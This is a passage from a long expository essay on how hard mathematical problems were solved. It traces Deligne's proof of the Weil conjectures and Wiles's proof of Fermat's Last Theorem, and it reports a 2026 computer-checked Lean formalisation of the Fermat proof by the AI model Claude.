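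2. The functional equation: a symmetry connects the value of the zeta function at T with its value at 1/(q^d T).
3. The Riemann hypothesis: each Pᵣ is a product of factors 1 − αT in which α has absolute value q^(r/2).
4. Betti numbers: if the variety comes from equations over ordinary numbers, the degree of Pᵣ is the r-th Betti number of the shape that those equations define over the complex numbers.

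Weil presented them so casually that one reviewer described the paper as an exposition of known results.

The conjectures are much easier to believe if one thinks of the points as fixed points. In the 1920s the topologist Solomon Lefschetz found a formula that counts the points a map from a shape to itself leaves in place. The formula depends only on what the map does to the shape's cohomology, a collection of vector spaces, one for each dimension, that record the holes. The points over the field of q elements are the fixed points of the Frobenius map, and the points over the field of qⁿ elements are the fixed points of Frobenius repeated n times. If varieties over finite fields had a cohomology like that of ordinary shapes, the formula would immediately give rationality. Each Pᵣ would come from the action of Frobenius on the r-th space, and each α would be an eigenvalue, a factor by which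 Frobenius stretches some direction in that space. Weil's 1949 paper does not mention cohomology, but Milne has no doubt that Weil knew this explanation.

Most mathematicians came to think that even proving rationality required such a theory. In 1959 Bernard Dwork surprised them by proving it without one. He used p-adic analysis, a form of calculus in which a number counts as small if a high power of the prime p divides it. In a letter to Grothendieck, Serre wrote that Dwork's main calculation was similar to Weil's own, and that Weil had tried to extend his method without success. Rationality was therefore the first of the four conjectures to be proved, by a fairly direct attack, while others were still building the general theory.

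### What Grothendieck built

In his memoir *Récoltes et Semailles*, Grothendieck compared a hard problem to a nut that can be opened with a hammer and chisel or softened in water. Jackson's *Comme Appelé du Néant* reports that he disliked the first approach, in which a mathematician takes a well-formulated problem and knocks away at it. He preferred to soak the nut for weeks or months until, in the translation on nLab, "the shell opens like a perfectly ripened avocado". He also compared this method to a rising sea. Arthur Ogus of Berkeley told Jackson that, in practice, if what you are trying to prove does not look almost obvious, you are not ready to work on it yet and should prepare the way. He was talking about when to attempt a proof, and added that one could still be ambitious in choosing what to work on.

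Grothendieck prepared the way to the Weil conjectures in two main steps. He first replaced varieties with more general spaces called schemes. Any number system with addition and multiplication that follow the usual rules gives a scheme. The points of the scheme are the system's prime ideals, the sets Dedekind had made out of Kummer's ideal primes. The whole numbers become a space with a point for each prime, plus one more that represents the ordinary fractions. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 then becomes a family of curves over this space, with the curve over the field of five elements above the point 5. This family contains both that curve and the one that leads to the torus, so mathematicians can compare the two, as Weil's conjecture about Betti numbers requires.

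The second step was to find the missing cohomology. Topologists detect holes by covering a shape with small patches and recording how the patches overlap. Over a finite field the obvious patches are too big to detect holes, because each patch of a curve leaves out only finitely many points. In a seminar in April 1958, Serre allowed another kind of patch, a second space that lies over the first in several smooth sheets. For example, the map from z to z² lays two sheets over the nonzero complex numbers. Walking once around 0 in the lower space leads from one sheet to the other, so the covering reveals the hole at 0 without any small patches.

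Serre's idea worked for cohomology in dimension one. After the talk, Grothendieck told him that it would give the Weil cohomology in every dimension. Grothendieck had seen that one can define cohomology using only a rule for which maps count as coverings, and that the "open sets" need not be subsets of the space. This led to étale cohomology.

A few years passed before anyone carried the idea out. Grothendieck had other work and, according to his student Luc Illusie, did not see how to begin. When Grothendieck came to Harvard in 1961, Michael Artin asked him "if it was all right if I thought about it", and then proved the first theorems. The two ran a seminar in 1963–64 that set out the theory.

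Étale cohomology gave a new proof of rationality and the first proofs of the functional equation and the conjecture about Betti numbers. Once the theory was in place, the arguments were short, which is how Grothendieck thought problems should be solved. Milne deduces the first two conjectures from the basic properties of the cohomology in a couple of pages. But the theory did not show that the numbers α have the predicted size, so the Riemann hypothesis for varieties was still open.

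### The standard conjectures

Étale cohomology lacks a way to measure lengths that would have settled the matter. In 1960 Serre, following a remark of Weil's, published a proof of an analogous theorem for varieties over the complex numbers, where the cohomology does have such lengths. After rescaling, the map in question preserves all of them. Because squared lengths are positive, a map that preserves lengths can only have eigenvalues of absolute value 1, and undoing the rescaling gives the size that Weil predicted.

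Over a finite field this is impossible. Serre had already explained to Grothendieck in the 1950s that no suitable cohomology can have real or rational coefficients, because certain elliptic curves have so many maps to themselves that these maps cannot all act on a real vector space of the required dimension. Étale cohomology instead uses ℓ-adic numbers, where ℓ is a prime other than p, and these cannot be usefully divided into positive and negative.

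Grothendieck first hoped to get around this by reducing every variety to curves, for which Weil had already proved the result. He told Serre in 1959 that he had a sketch of such a proof. It depended on showing that every variety is, apart from minor modifications, a quotient of a product of curves, and Serre found a counterexample. According to Serre, Weil also tried and failed to prove a positivity result for surfaces in about 1965.

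About 1964, Grothendieck and Bombieri independently formulated the standard conjectures, which together imply the Riemann hypothesis for varieties by an argument much like Serre's. The conjectures concern algebraic cycles, which are combinations of smaller varieties inside a given one. Under the conjectures of Lefschetz type, certain natural operations on cohomology come from algebraic cycles. Intersection numbers of cycles are ordinary integers, even on a variety over a finite field, so they can be positive or negative. The conjecture of Hodge type is a rule about their signs, and it generalises the inequality Weil used on his surface of pairs.

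In 1969 Grothendieck called proving the standard conjectures, along with resolution of singularities, the most urgent task in algebraic geometry. Most mathematicians came to assume that proving these conjectures was the way to prove Weil's remaining one. The plan was a good example of developing general theory first, but it had replaced one unsolved problem with several others that nobody knew how to solve either.

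### Rankin's squares and Deligne's high powers

Deligne had studied under Grothendieck and had also attended lectures on modular forms, a class of highly symmetric functions. A famous example is the infinite product x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…, which expands to x − 24x² + 252x³ − …. In 1916 Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p the coefficient of x^p in this expansion has size at most 2p^(11/2). Serre realised that the exponent 11/2 should be related to the Weil conjectures, and by the late 1960s Deligne understood how.

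Robert Rankin had made partial progress on Ramanujan's conjecture in 1939. When Deligne won the 2013 Abel Prize, he told the mathematician Timothy Gowers that the easy estimates missed the right exponent by 1/2 and Rankin's by 1/4. He said that as soon as he saw Rankin's improvement, he knew that "one had to understand what he was doing".

Rankin had squared the coefficients to form a series with terms c(n)²/nˢ, where c(n) is the coefficient of xⁿ. None of these terms is negative, and Edmund Landau had proved that the first singularity of such a series, a point where the function blows up or otherwise misbehaves, determines where the series converges. Where it converges, no single term can be larger than the total, so locating the singularity gives a bound on every coefficient. In Ramanujan's problem it was hard to get enough information about singularities, but Deligne saw that Grothendieck's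 theory provided it quite easily for varieties over finite fields.

Deligne first proved the case of a hypersurface (a variety defined by one equation) of odd dimension d. In Milne's presentation of the argument, Deligne varied the coefficients of the equation along a line, which made the hypersurface one member of a family. Each member has numbers α from the middle dimension of its cohomology, and Deligne combined these into one zeta function for the family. This function is built from sums of powers of the α's, and the sums are rational but may be negative. He then replaced the cohomology with its 2m-th tensor power, a larger space on which the eigenvalues are the products of 2m of the α's. This raises each sum to the power 2m, and an even power of a rational number cannot be negative. Deligne thus got the positivity he needed without proving anything about cycles.

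Next he had to find the singularity. By a formula of Grothendieck's, it depends only on the parts of the tensor power that stay the same when one follows the cohomology around loops in the family. Deligne proved that the loops mix up the cohomology as thoroughly as they can while preserving its intersection pairing. The only parts that stay the same are therefore those that come from multiplying copies of the pairing, and on these the Frobenius map acts as multiplication by q^(md). The line along which the coefficients vary adds one more factor of q, and it adds only one factor no matter how large m is. Landau's theorem then gives

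|α|^(2m) ≤ q^(md+1), and so |α| ≤ q^(d/2 + 1/(2m)).

The unwanted factor of q has become q^(1/(2m)), which approaches 1 as m grows. For a cubic curve over the field of five elements, where the true value of |α| is √5 ≈ 2.236, the upper bound is 5 for m = 1, about 2.42 for m = 10 and about 2.25 for m = 100. Since the bound holds for every m, |α| is at most q^(d/2). The number q^d/α is also an eigenvalue and obeys the same bound, so |α| is exactly q^(d/2).

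This was a new case, and Deligne told Gowers that it made him confident he could complete the proof. For a general variety he used a technique that Lefschetz had developed in the 1920s, and that he and Nicholas Katz had already adapted to finite fields. He sliced the variety with a family of hyperplanes that all pass through a common axis, and argued by induction on the dimension. A theorem of David Kazhdan and Grigory Margulis shows that the loops again mix the cohomology enough. The resulting bound is still off by a factor of up to √q in either direction. Deligne removed this factor by applying the bound to the product of the variety with itself many times over, where the eigenvalues include high powers of α but the factor is still √q, and then taking a root again.

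Robert Langlands had already made a similar argument in 1970, taking a root and letting the power grow. He remarked that Rankin's method would prove a general form of Ramanujan's conjecture if one knew enough about the singularities of a whole family of series. According to Katz, Deligne studied Rankin's paper to understand this remark. Deligne could prove what Langlands had to assume because he was working over finite fields and had Grothendieck's formula.

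Deligne (1974) published the proof in *La conjecture de Weil. I*, after giving six lectures at Cambridge in July 1973. Rankin's incomplete attack on Ramanujan's conjecture had helped to prove Weil's, which in turn implied Ramanujan's. Grothendieck had hoped to derive the Riemann hypothesis from the standard conjectures, which presuppose a theorem called hard Lefschetz. Deligne instead used the Riemann hypothesis to obtain some of these statements. He deduced hard Lefschetz for étale cohomology from his results on zeta functions, and his theorem also implies one of the standard conjectures of Lefschetz type for varieties over a finite field.

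### Grothendieck's reaction and Serre's question

Grothendieck was no longer part of the effort. He had resigned from his institute near Paris in May 1970 in a dispute over military funding and turned to political campaigning. Steven Landsburg writes on his blog The Big Questions that the solution disappointed Grothendieck, who wanted to understand geometry and to test his belief that difficult problems become easy if one generalises enough. Deligne, in Landsburg's account, immersed the problem in the theory but took out a chisel at the last minute. Landsburg also writes, from secondhand reports, that Grothendieck "never forgave him". Grothendieck had another grievance against Deligne, who had refused to resign with him in 1970.

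In a 1986 letter, which Landsburg quotes, Serre asked Grothendieck why he had given up most of his mathematical work. Serre accepted that the rising tide of general theories had succeeded in algebraic geometry and in topological vector spaces, Grothendieck's first field, but thought its success "not so clear for number theory". He asked whether Grothendieck had realised around 1968–1970 that the method was powerless against such questions, and that they needed a different style that he did not like. As far as Landsburg knows, Grothendieck never answered.

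Deligne's proof partly supports Serre. Weil's remaining conjecture is about the exact size of certain numbers, and the idea that settled it came from a mathematician improving an estimate. Baez (2019), in *The Riemann Hypothesis (Part 3)*, remarks that he cannot imagine Grothendieck talking about an estimate that was off by 1/4. But without étale cohomology, Deligne would have had no α's to bound in the family and no formula for the singularities. *Valeurs propres des endomorphismes de Frobenius* (Serre, 1974), which explains the proof for the Bourbaki seminar, begins with a summary of Grothendieck's results. Will Sawin, commenting on Baez's post, calls the nut "only very slightly unripe" and sees the rest of Deligne's work as a complete vindication of Grothendieck's ideas. He adds that Gérard Laumon later developed tools that simplify the proof and perhaps should have been part of the background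 theory from the start.

So it is fairer to say that the general theory was necessary for this proof but not sufficient. Nobody knows whether it would have become sufficient if Grothendieck had continued after 1970. By then his plan had gone about six years without a proof of the standard conjectures, which is not long for a problem this hard.

Only some of the work behind the proof was aimed at the Weil conjectures. Serre, Grothendieck and Artin developed étale cohomology with the conjectures in mind. Rankin could not have had them in mind in 1939, ten years before Weil published them. Deligne had learned about modular forms out of general interest, but he was aiming at the conjectures by the time he studied Rankin's method. When Gowers asked him whether it was just good luck that he knew about both subjects, Deligne emphatically said yes.

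For the last step, Deligne took the idea of squaring the coefficients from Rankin and the use of high powers from Langlands, but he devised the family, the analysis of the loops and the induction himself. Direct attempts had by then produced Weil's theorem for curves and Dwork's proof of rationality, and the failed attempts to extend Weil's positivity argument had shown where the difficulty lay. Deligne attributed the solution to the gap between what people could do in modular forms and in Grothendieck's theory. Someone who knew only modular forms would have had no reason to apply Rankin's method to varieties, and someone who knew only Grothendieck's theory would probably have gone on trying to prove the standard conjectures.

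### The standard conjectures since 1974

Those who kept trying made little progress for decades. In 2015 Milne wrote that almost nothing was known about the conjecture of Hodge type over finite fields beyond surfaces. He reported that Deligne had suggested looking for a good theory of motives, Grothendieck's proposed common source of all cohomology theories, that did not depend on proving the conjectures. Still, Sawin credits the idea of motives with helping on countless problems in geometry and number theory, even though it contributed nothing to the Weil conjectures.

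More recent progress has been mostly on abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. Broe (2026), in *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds over finite fields*, completed the proof of all the standard conjectures for abelian varieties of dimension four. The Tate conjecture predicts which cohomology classes come from algebraic cycles. Broe proved it for these varieties by lifting them to the complex numbers, where Eyal Markman had recently proved enough of the corresponding statement, the Hodge conjecture. In one type of case this fails in dimension four, so Broe multiplied the variety by two copies of a suitable elliptic curve, applied Markman's theorem in dimension six, and deduced the four-dimensional result from that.

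The standard conjectures remain unproved for varieties in general. *Incidence equivalence, a survey* (2026) notes that some of them are open even over the complex numbers, where the conjecture of Hodge type has long been a theorem. In *The Tate Conjecture in Positive Characteristic*, Sun (2026) announced on 24 November 2026 a proof of the Tate conjecture for all smooth projective varieties over finite fields. Milne had shown earlier that a strong form of this conjecture implies the standard conjectures of both types over finite fields. If Sun's short argument survives examination by specialists and gives that strong form, it will prove the standard conjectures that Grothendieck's plan required, more than fifty years after Deligne proved the last of the Weil conjectures without them.

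## Fermat's Last Theorem through elliptic curves, 1955–1995

The study of modular forms, which had helped Deligne finish the Weil conjectures, also led to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1955 the Japanese mathematician Yutaka Taniyama proposed a connection between modular forms and elliptic curves. For the next thirty years number theorists studied his conjecture for reasons that had nothing to do with Fermat's equation. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet of the University of California, Berkeley, proved that Fermat's theorem would follow from part of the conjecture. Andrew Wiles, then at Princeton, began trying to prove that part as soon as he heard of Ribet's result, and finished in 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

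### Elliptic curves and modular forms

An elliptic curve over the rational numbers consists of the solutions of an equation y² = x³ + ax + b, where a and b are fractions and the cubic has no repeated root, together with a point at infinity. One can add two points by drawing the line through them, finding the third point where it meets the curve, and reflecting that point in the x-axis. Fermat knew this method in another form. Wiles explained in *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (Raussen, 2016) that Fermat noticed that one or two rational solutions sometimes generate infinitely many more, while other equations have none. The equation x³ + y³ = z³, the case n = 3 of Fermat's Last Theorem, becomes an elliptic curve after a change of variables. The equations with larger exponents do not, so any link between them and elliptic curves had to be less obvious.

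For each prime ℓ one can also count the points of the curve over the field of ℓ elements. The count is ℓ + 1 − t(ℓ), where t(ℓ) is an error term whose size Hasse bounded by 2√ℓ. The curve y² + y = x³ − x², which a change of variables brings into the form above, has 5 points over each of the fields of 2, 3 and 5 elements and 10 points over the field of 7 elements, so t(2) = −2, t(3) = −1, t(5) = 1 and t(7) = −2.

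The definition of a modular form involves no counting. The forms needed here are functions f of a complex number z with positive imaginary part, and they satisfy

f((az + b)/(cz + d)) = (cz + d)² f(z)

for all whole numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc = 1 and N divides c. N is the level of the form, and the exponent 2 is its weight (Ramanujan's form has level 1 and weight 12). Only cusp forms, which also vanish at the edges of their domain, matter here. Putting a = b = d = 1 and c = 0 gives f(z + 1) = f(z), so one can write f as a power series in q = e^(2πiz). Up to a constant factor, there is just one cusp form of weight 2 and level 11:

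q(1 − q)²(1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q²²)²… = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ − …

The coefficients of q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷ are −2, −1, 1 and −2, the same as the error terms of the curve above. The agreement continues for every prime except 11; modulo 11, the curve has a singular point.

An elliptic curve is modular if some cusp form of weight 2 matches its error terms in this way. The conjecture of Taniyama, Shimura and Weil is that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular. The level of the matching form should be the curve's conductor, whose prime factors are the primes at which the curve becomes singular. The curve above has conductor 11.

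Taniyama stated his version of the conjecture in 1955, and Goro Shimura refined it. Few people knew of it until 1967, when Weil published conceptual evidence for it. *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wiles, 1995) notes that Weil left the conjecture as an exercise for the interested reader. Weil's work also let mathematicians test the conjecture on particular curves, and the evidence for it grew. But before Wiles's work, they had proved it for only finitely many curves, counting curves that are isomorphic over the complex numbers as one.

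Number theorists had good reasons to want a proof of the modularity conjecture. They combine an elliptic curve's error terms into an L-function, which resembles Riemann's zeta function and is defined by a product that converges only when the real part of s is greater than 3/2. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, from the 1960s, relates the curve's rational solutions to the behaviour of this function at s = 1, outside that range. If the curve is modular, the function extends to every s, so its behaviour at 1 is at least defined. According to Simon Singh's *The Whole Story*, mathematicians in the 1970s were already writing papers that assumed the modularity conjecture. Wiles told Raussen that this conjecture was a roadblock in the middle of modern mathematics, whereas professionals had all but forgotten Fermat's problem and could have left it aside almost forever.

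### Frey's curve

The study of torsion points linked Fermat's equation to elliptic curves. A point on an elliptic curve has order p if p is the smallest number of copies of it that add up to the point at infinity. Early in the twentieth century B. Levi listed the orders he thought possible for points with rational coordinates, and Andrew Ogg revived the question in the 1960s. Yves Hellegouarch in France and Gerhard Frey in Germany were among those who took it up. Frey recalls the hope that a point of large order would impose such strict conditions at each prime that together they would contradict a known fact about the whole curve.

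In 1977 Frey published results that linked such curves closely to Fermat's equation. If u and v are whole numbers, one can enlarge the rational numbers by including the coordinates of all the points of order p on the curve y² = x(x − u)(x − v). In the larger system, the ideals generated by u, v and u − v are all p-th powers, apart from factors of 2. Since v + (u − v) = u, this is nearly a solution of Fermat's equation with exponent p, in the ideal sense that Kummer had introduced. For most curves the larger system is so big that the near-solution gives little information.

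Barry Mazur of Harvard had meanwhile settled the original question by proving, in a 1976 paper, that a rational point of prime order has order at most 7. Frey writes that much of the research on torsion points became obsolete, but that it was now exciting to reverse the argument. He could start from a supposed solution of Fermat's equation and produce a curve, instead of using a curve to produce something like a solution.

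Suppose that a^p + b^p = c^p, where p is a prime greater than 3 and a, b and c are nonzero whole numbers with no common factor. The curve is

y² = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p).

Hellegouarch had already written down the curve y² = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p) in his 1972 doctoral thesis but, according to Andrew Sutherland's MIT lecture notes *Fermat's Last Theorem* (2022), did not get very far with it. The roots of the cubic are 0, a^p and −b^p, so the differences between them are a^p, b^p and a^p + b^p. The last equals c^p only because a, b and c solve Fermat's equation, which makes all three differences p-th powers.

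The discriminant of Frey's curve, which comes from squaring the product of the differences between the roots, is (abc)^(2p) divided by 2⁸, while its conductor is only the product of the distinct primes that divide abc. Lucien Szpiro conjectured that the discriminant of an elliptic curve can never be much larger than the sixth power of the conductor, and for large p Frey's curve would violate this conjecture. Around 1984 Frey suggested that the curve would also violate Taniyama's conjecture, because it could not be modular. If he was right, proving that every elliptic curve is modular would prove that Frey's curve does not exist, and therefore that Fermat's equation has no solution.

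### Lowering the level to 2

Frey had good reasons for his suggestion but no proof. Serre identified the missing step and stated it precisely as a claim about modular forms, which became known as the epsilon conjecture.

The claim concerns the points of order p. Over the complex numbers, an elliptic curve has p² points for which p copies add up to the point at infinity, and two of these points generate all the others. The permutations in the Galois group respect addition, so a two-by-two matrix of remainders modulo p describes each one by recording where it sends the two generators. Mathematicians call this system of matrices a Galois representation. For every prime ℓ outside a finite set, there is a permutation that behaves like raising to the power ℓ, and the diagonal entries of its matrix add up to t(ℓ) modulo p. The representation therefore gives the curve's error terms only modulo p.

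Modular forms of different levels can give the same remainders. For example, the curve y² + xy = x³ + x² − 11x has conductor 33, and its error terms at 2, 5 and 7 are 1, −2 and 4. The corresponding terms for the curve with conductor 11 are −2, 1 and −2. The differences are 3, −3 and 6, and the difference at every other prime is also a multiple of 3, leaving aside 3 and 11. A form of level 11 can therefore replace the form of level 33 modulo 3.

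One can predict this from the discriminant of the second curve, 88,209, which is 3⁶ × 11². Serre's recipe for the lowest possible level modulo p removes from the conductor any prime that divides it exactly once and whose exponent in the discriminant is a multiple of p. Here p is 3. The exponent of 3 is 6, so 3 is removed and the level drops from 33 to 11. The prime 11 stays because its exponent is 2.

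Frey's curve is semistable, meaning that no prime divides its conductor more than once. Every odd prime in its discriminant has an exponent that is a multiple of 2p, so one can remove all of these primes from the level. The prime 2 remains because dividing the discriminant by 2⁸ leaves 2 with an exponent that is not a multiple of p. If Frey's curve were modular, some cusp form of weight 2 and level 2 would match it modulo p, but no such form exists. Gluing together the values of z that the symmetries of level N relate to each other produces a surface, and the number of independent cusp forms of weight 2 is the number of holes in that surface. At level 11 the surface has one hole, so there is one form, but at level 2 it is a sphere, which has no holes.

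Ribet proved in the summer of 1986 that the level can be lowered in this way. He needed to know that the representation is irreducible, meaning that no smaller group of p points is preserved by all the permutations. For this he could rely on Mazur's work, which had ended the earlier research on torsion. Proving that every semistable curve is modular would now be enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

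Most number theorists did not see this as a practical route. According to the citation for Wiles's 2016 Abel Prize, the modularity conjecture was widely believed to be "completely inaccessible" at the time. Sutherland's notes add that mathematicians took the new link as evidence of how hard modularity must be to prove, since modularity implied a theorem that had resisted proof for 350 years.

### Wiles's proof of modularity

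A curve is modular if the coefficients of some modular form equal the curve's error terms. Wiles approached this equality by comparing remainders, first modulo 3 and then modulo 9, 27 and so on. Hasse's bound limits the size of each error term t(ℓ), so the remainder modulo a high enough power of 3 determines the term.

Wiles first tried powers of 2, and it took him several months to see that he should use 3 instead. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had already proved the first step for 3, showing that the representation modulo 3 comes from a modular form whenever it is irreducible. Langlands's methods depend on breaking a group down in steps of prime size. The invertible two-by-two matrices modulo 3, ignoring scaling, form a group with the same structure as the 24 permutations of four objects. This group can be broken down in such steps, which is why quartic equations have a formula.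 Modulo 5, the group has the structure of the 120 permutations of five objects. It cannot be broken down in this way, which is also why there is no general formula for quintic equations.

Wiles next had to get from remainders modulo 3 to remainders modulo every power of 3. A representation modulo 3 can have many lifts, which are representations modulo higher powers of 3 that reduce to it. In the 1980s Mazur had shown how to describe all the lifts that meet certain conditions with a single ring R, a system with addition and multiplication that follow the usual rules. A second ring, T, describes the lifts that come from modular forms. Since R describes these lifts too, there is a map from R onto T. Wiles had to prove that this map sends different elements of R to different elements of T, which would make the two rings the same. Every lift that meets the conditions, including the one that belongs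 to the elliptic curve, would then come from a modular form.

The turning point came in the spring of 1991. Years earlier, a paper by Ernst Kunz in commutative algebra, the general theory of such rings, had suggested to Wiles a number that he could attach to a ring. He was already using a different number for another purpose, and he learned from John Tate's account of Grothendieck's duality theory that the two are equal for a well-behaved class of rings. He then realised that any ring for which they are equal belongs to that class. This test let him compare R and T by computation and reduce the whole problem to forms of the lowest possible level. He still had to bound the size of the Selmer group, a distant relative of the class groups that Kummer had used.

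The remaining obstacle was that for some semistable curves the representation modulo 3 is reducible, so the theorem of Langlands and Tunnell does not apply. Wiles found a way around this in May 1993 while reading a paper of Mazur's. For a semistable curve, the representations modulo 3 and modulo 5 cannot both be reducible, so in these cases the one modulo 5 is irreducible. Wiles showed that there is a second semistable curve with the same representation modulo 5 but an irreducible one modulo 3. The first part of the proof shows that this second curve is modular, so its representation modulo 5 comes from a modular form. The original curve has the same representation modulo 5, so Wiles could lift from 5 instead of 3 to prove that the original curve is modular.

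### The gap of 1993

Wiles announced the proof in three lectures in Cambridge on 21–23 June 1993. That autumn, after questions from Nicholas Katz, who was checking the manuscript, he realised that the bound on the Selmer group was not secure. He said in NOVA's *Solving Fermat* that the error was so subtle that even a mathematician would need to study it for two or three months to understand it.

Until the summer of 1991, Wiles tried to control the Selmer group by allowing extra primes, called auxiliary primes, into the level of the modular forms, but he could not find a way to combine the results for different sets of primes. In August he learned of a construction by Matthias Flach that looked like the first step towards an Euler system, a linked family of objects, one for each of many primes, that gives an upper bound on the size of a group like the Selmer group. He dropped his own approach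 and extended Flach's. By the autumn of 1992 he believed he had a complete Euler system, but the construction turned out to be incomplete and possibly flawed.

Taylor joined Wiles in January 1994, and they tried without success to repair the Euler system argument. They then spent months on a new argument based on powers of 2, which failed in August. Taylor still thought the Euler system might be repairable, so in September Wiles looked at it one last time, if only to describe the obstruction more precisely. On 19 September he found a way to complete the proof using the approach he had abandoned three years earlier.

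The idea was to use auxiliary primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by a high power of 3. Allowing these primes into the level makes R and T larger but simpler. As the power of 3 increases, one can glue the enlarged versions of T together into something like a ring of power series in a fixed number of variables. R needs no more variables than that, so R and T must be the same. Removing the auxiliary primes shows that they also agree at the lowest level.

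Singh writes that the cause of the failure was exactly what made the older approach succeed. Wiles's own account is more complicated. He noticed the importance of the special primes in 1992, while trying to extend Flach's method. At the Cambridge conference in 1993, Ehud de Shalit told him about a result that would help with the gluing. In early 1994 Henri Darmon urged him to present part of his old work, and in the resulting lecture he switched to the special primes "almost unconsciously". All three ingredients came to him after he had given up the older approach, one of them while he was working on the approach that failed.

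Wiles's main paper appeared in 1995 with a companion paper by Taylor and Wiles that contains the new argument. In 1999, Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor extended the method to all elliptic curves over the rational numbers, proving the full Taniyama–Shimura–Weil conjecture.

### Wiles's career as evidence

Wiles found Fermat's problem in a library book when he was ten and decided he had to solve it. In his teens he tried methods that Fermat might have known, and as a student he worked through eighteenth- and nineteenth-century ones. When he became a researcher he put the problem aside. He told NOVA that the only available techniques were 130 years old and did not seem to get to the root of the problem, so one could spend years on it and get nowhere.

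John Coates supervised Wiles's doctorate at Cambridge and suggested that he work on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Together they proved the first result on the conjecture that covered a whole family of elliptic curves. Wiles later solved a major problem in Iwasawa theory, which studies how class numbers and similar quantities vary through infinite towers of number systems. In the process he developed results on Galois representations and modular forms. He told Raussen that it was "a wonderful coincidence" that elliptic curves turned out to matter for Fermat's Last Theorem.

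At the end of the summer of 1986, a friend mentioned Ribet's theorem to Wiles over iced tea. Wiles began work on modularity at once and told almost nobody but his wife. According to Simon Singh, he hid what he was doing by publishing a large, nearly finished piece of research in small parts, about one every six months. Nielsen uses those papers as evidence that Wiles needed to keep contributing to other problems. If Singh is right, that evidence is weaker, because the papers were mostly a cover and required little new work.

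Advocates of indirect work can point out that Wiles spent more than a decade on other problems and needed what he learned there. He began with Galois representations because he had been using them in Iwasawa theory, and his use of auxiliary primes grew out of a technique from the same work. A student who insisted on a direct attack in 1975 would probably have spent those years refining Kummer's methods. Edwards concluded in a 1978 survey that Fermat's claim was not a subject of current research because nobody knew how to attack it. Frey comments that the methods for solving it already existed by then, but in other parts of number theory.

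Those who favour direct work can answer that modularity had been a famous conjecture for decades without anyone coming close to proving it, and that the person who did prove it was trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Specialists who cared about elliptic curves for their own sake had at least as much reason to try, but many of them thought the problem hopeless. Wiles told Raussen that Ribet's theorem convinced him Fermat's problem must have a solution, because mathematics could not go on for another five hundred years without settling modularity. He then worked on it for eight years. When asked afterwards what he had learned, he advised others to "always try the problem that matters most to you".

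In the same interview Wiles also said, more cautiously, that it is fine to work on any problem, provided that it generates interesting mathematics along the way, even if one never solves it. Fermat's equation did not meet this condition for him in 1975, but modularity did in 1986, because partial results about it would be worth having. This is probably the most useful lesson of his career for someone choosing a problem. Even after Ribet's theorem, Wiles thought that the methods he needed might not exist for another hundred years, but a failed attempt would no longer be a waste.

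Wiles's story is only one case, and an unusual one. Many mathematicians must have put aside a childhood problem and never had a reason to return to it, and others may have spent eight years on a conjecture and failed, but they don't get interviewed about it. Without Wiles, other people might have proved modularity a few years later, since much of the machinery was new and developing quickly.

The answers to the four questions differ depending on whether one asks about Fermat's theorem or about the conjecture that implied it:

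| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Modularity of semistable curves |
|---|---|---|
| Did the toolmakers have it in view? | Mostly not, until Frey's suggestion | Some did, such as Mazur with his rings of lifts; Langlands and Tunnell were working on a different conjecture |
| Was the solver aiming at it? | Yes, since childhood | Yes, from 1986, in order to prove Fermat |
| Did the solver devise the closing step for it? | Ribet had already supplied the link from modularity | Yes, including the test for R and T and, with Taylor, the gluing argument |
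| What had direct attempts yielded? | Proofs for every exponent up to 4 million by 1993, but no general method | Proofs for finitely many curves, and a great deal of numerical evidence |

Wiles's proof was therefore a direct attack on the modularity conjecture, itself a central problem, and an indirect attack on the more famous Fermat's Last Theorem. Kummer's work also combined a direct and an indirect attack, but he came to Fermat's equation late, whereas Wiles chose to work on modularity because of it.

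### The computer-checked proof

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The company's AI model Claude wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of a proof. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced about 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a project to formalise the theorem since 2024, compiled the code and confirmed the result in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog.

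Claude followed the original route through Frey, Serre, Ribet and Wiles, as Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had set it out in 1995. This part of the formal proof covers prime exponents from 17 upwards, because it relies on a result like Mazur's, that Frey's curve cannot have a rational point of such an order. Kummer's 1847 proof for regular primes covers the smaller exponents, since the smallest irregular prime is 37. Four mathematicians had already formalised that proof.

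In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the published papers. Some intermediate results in the code are narrower than the published versions because Claude proved only what Frey's curve requires. The code defines a modular curve by matching coefficients, as above, and Asher did not find a formal proof that this agrees with the more geometric definition in the papers. None of the differences he examined turned out to be an error in the code or the literature.

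Buzzard thinks the formal proof adds essentially nothing to the mathematics, since he was already 99.9% sure the theorem was right. He finds it exciting because he expects machines to expose gaps in other work, as some papers in number theory assume results that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down in full. His own project continues. He promised his funders only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s, but he is formalising a more recent proof than Claude's, adding the basic objects of modern number theory to Lean's mathematical library, and writing a guide that lets people explore the argument.

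## The Poincaré conjecture, 1904–2003: proved as part of a larger conjecture

The Poincaré conjecture has a more straightforward history than Fermat's problem, which Wiles set aside until other people had connected it to his own field. Richard Hamilton, an American geometer, began work on a new method in the 1970s and turned it into a plan for proving the conjecture. Grigori Perelman of St Petersburg completed the plan in 2002 and 2003. Both aimed at the conjecture, or at a larger one that contains it, but their main tool came from outside topology.

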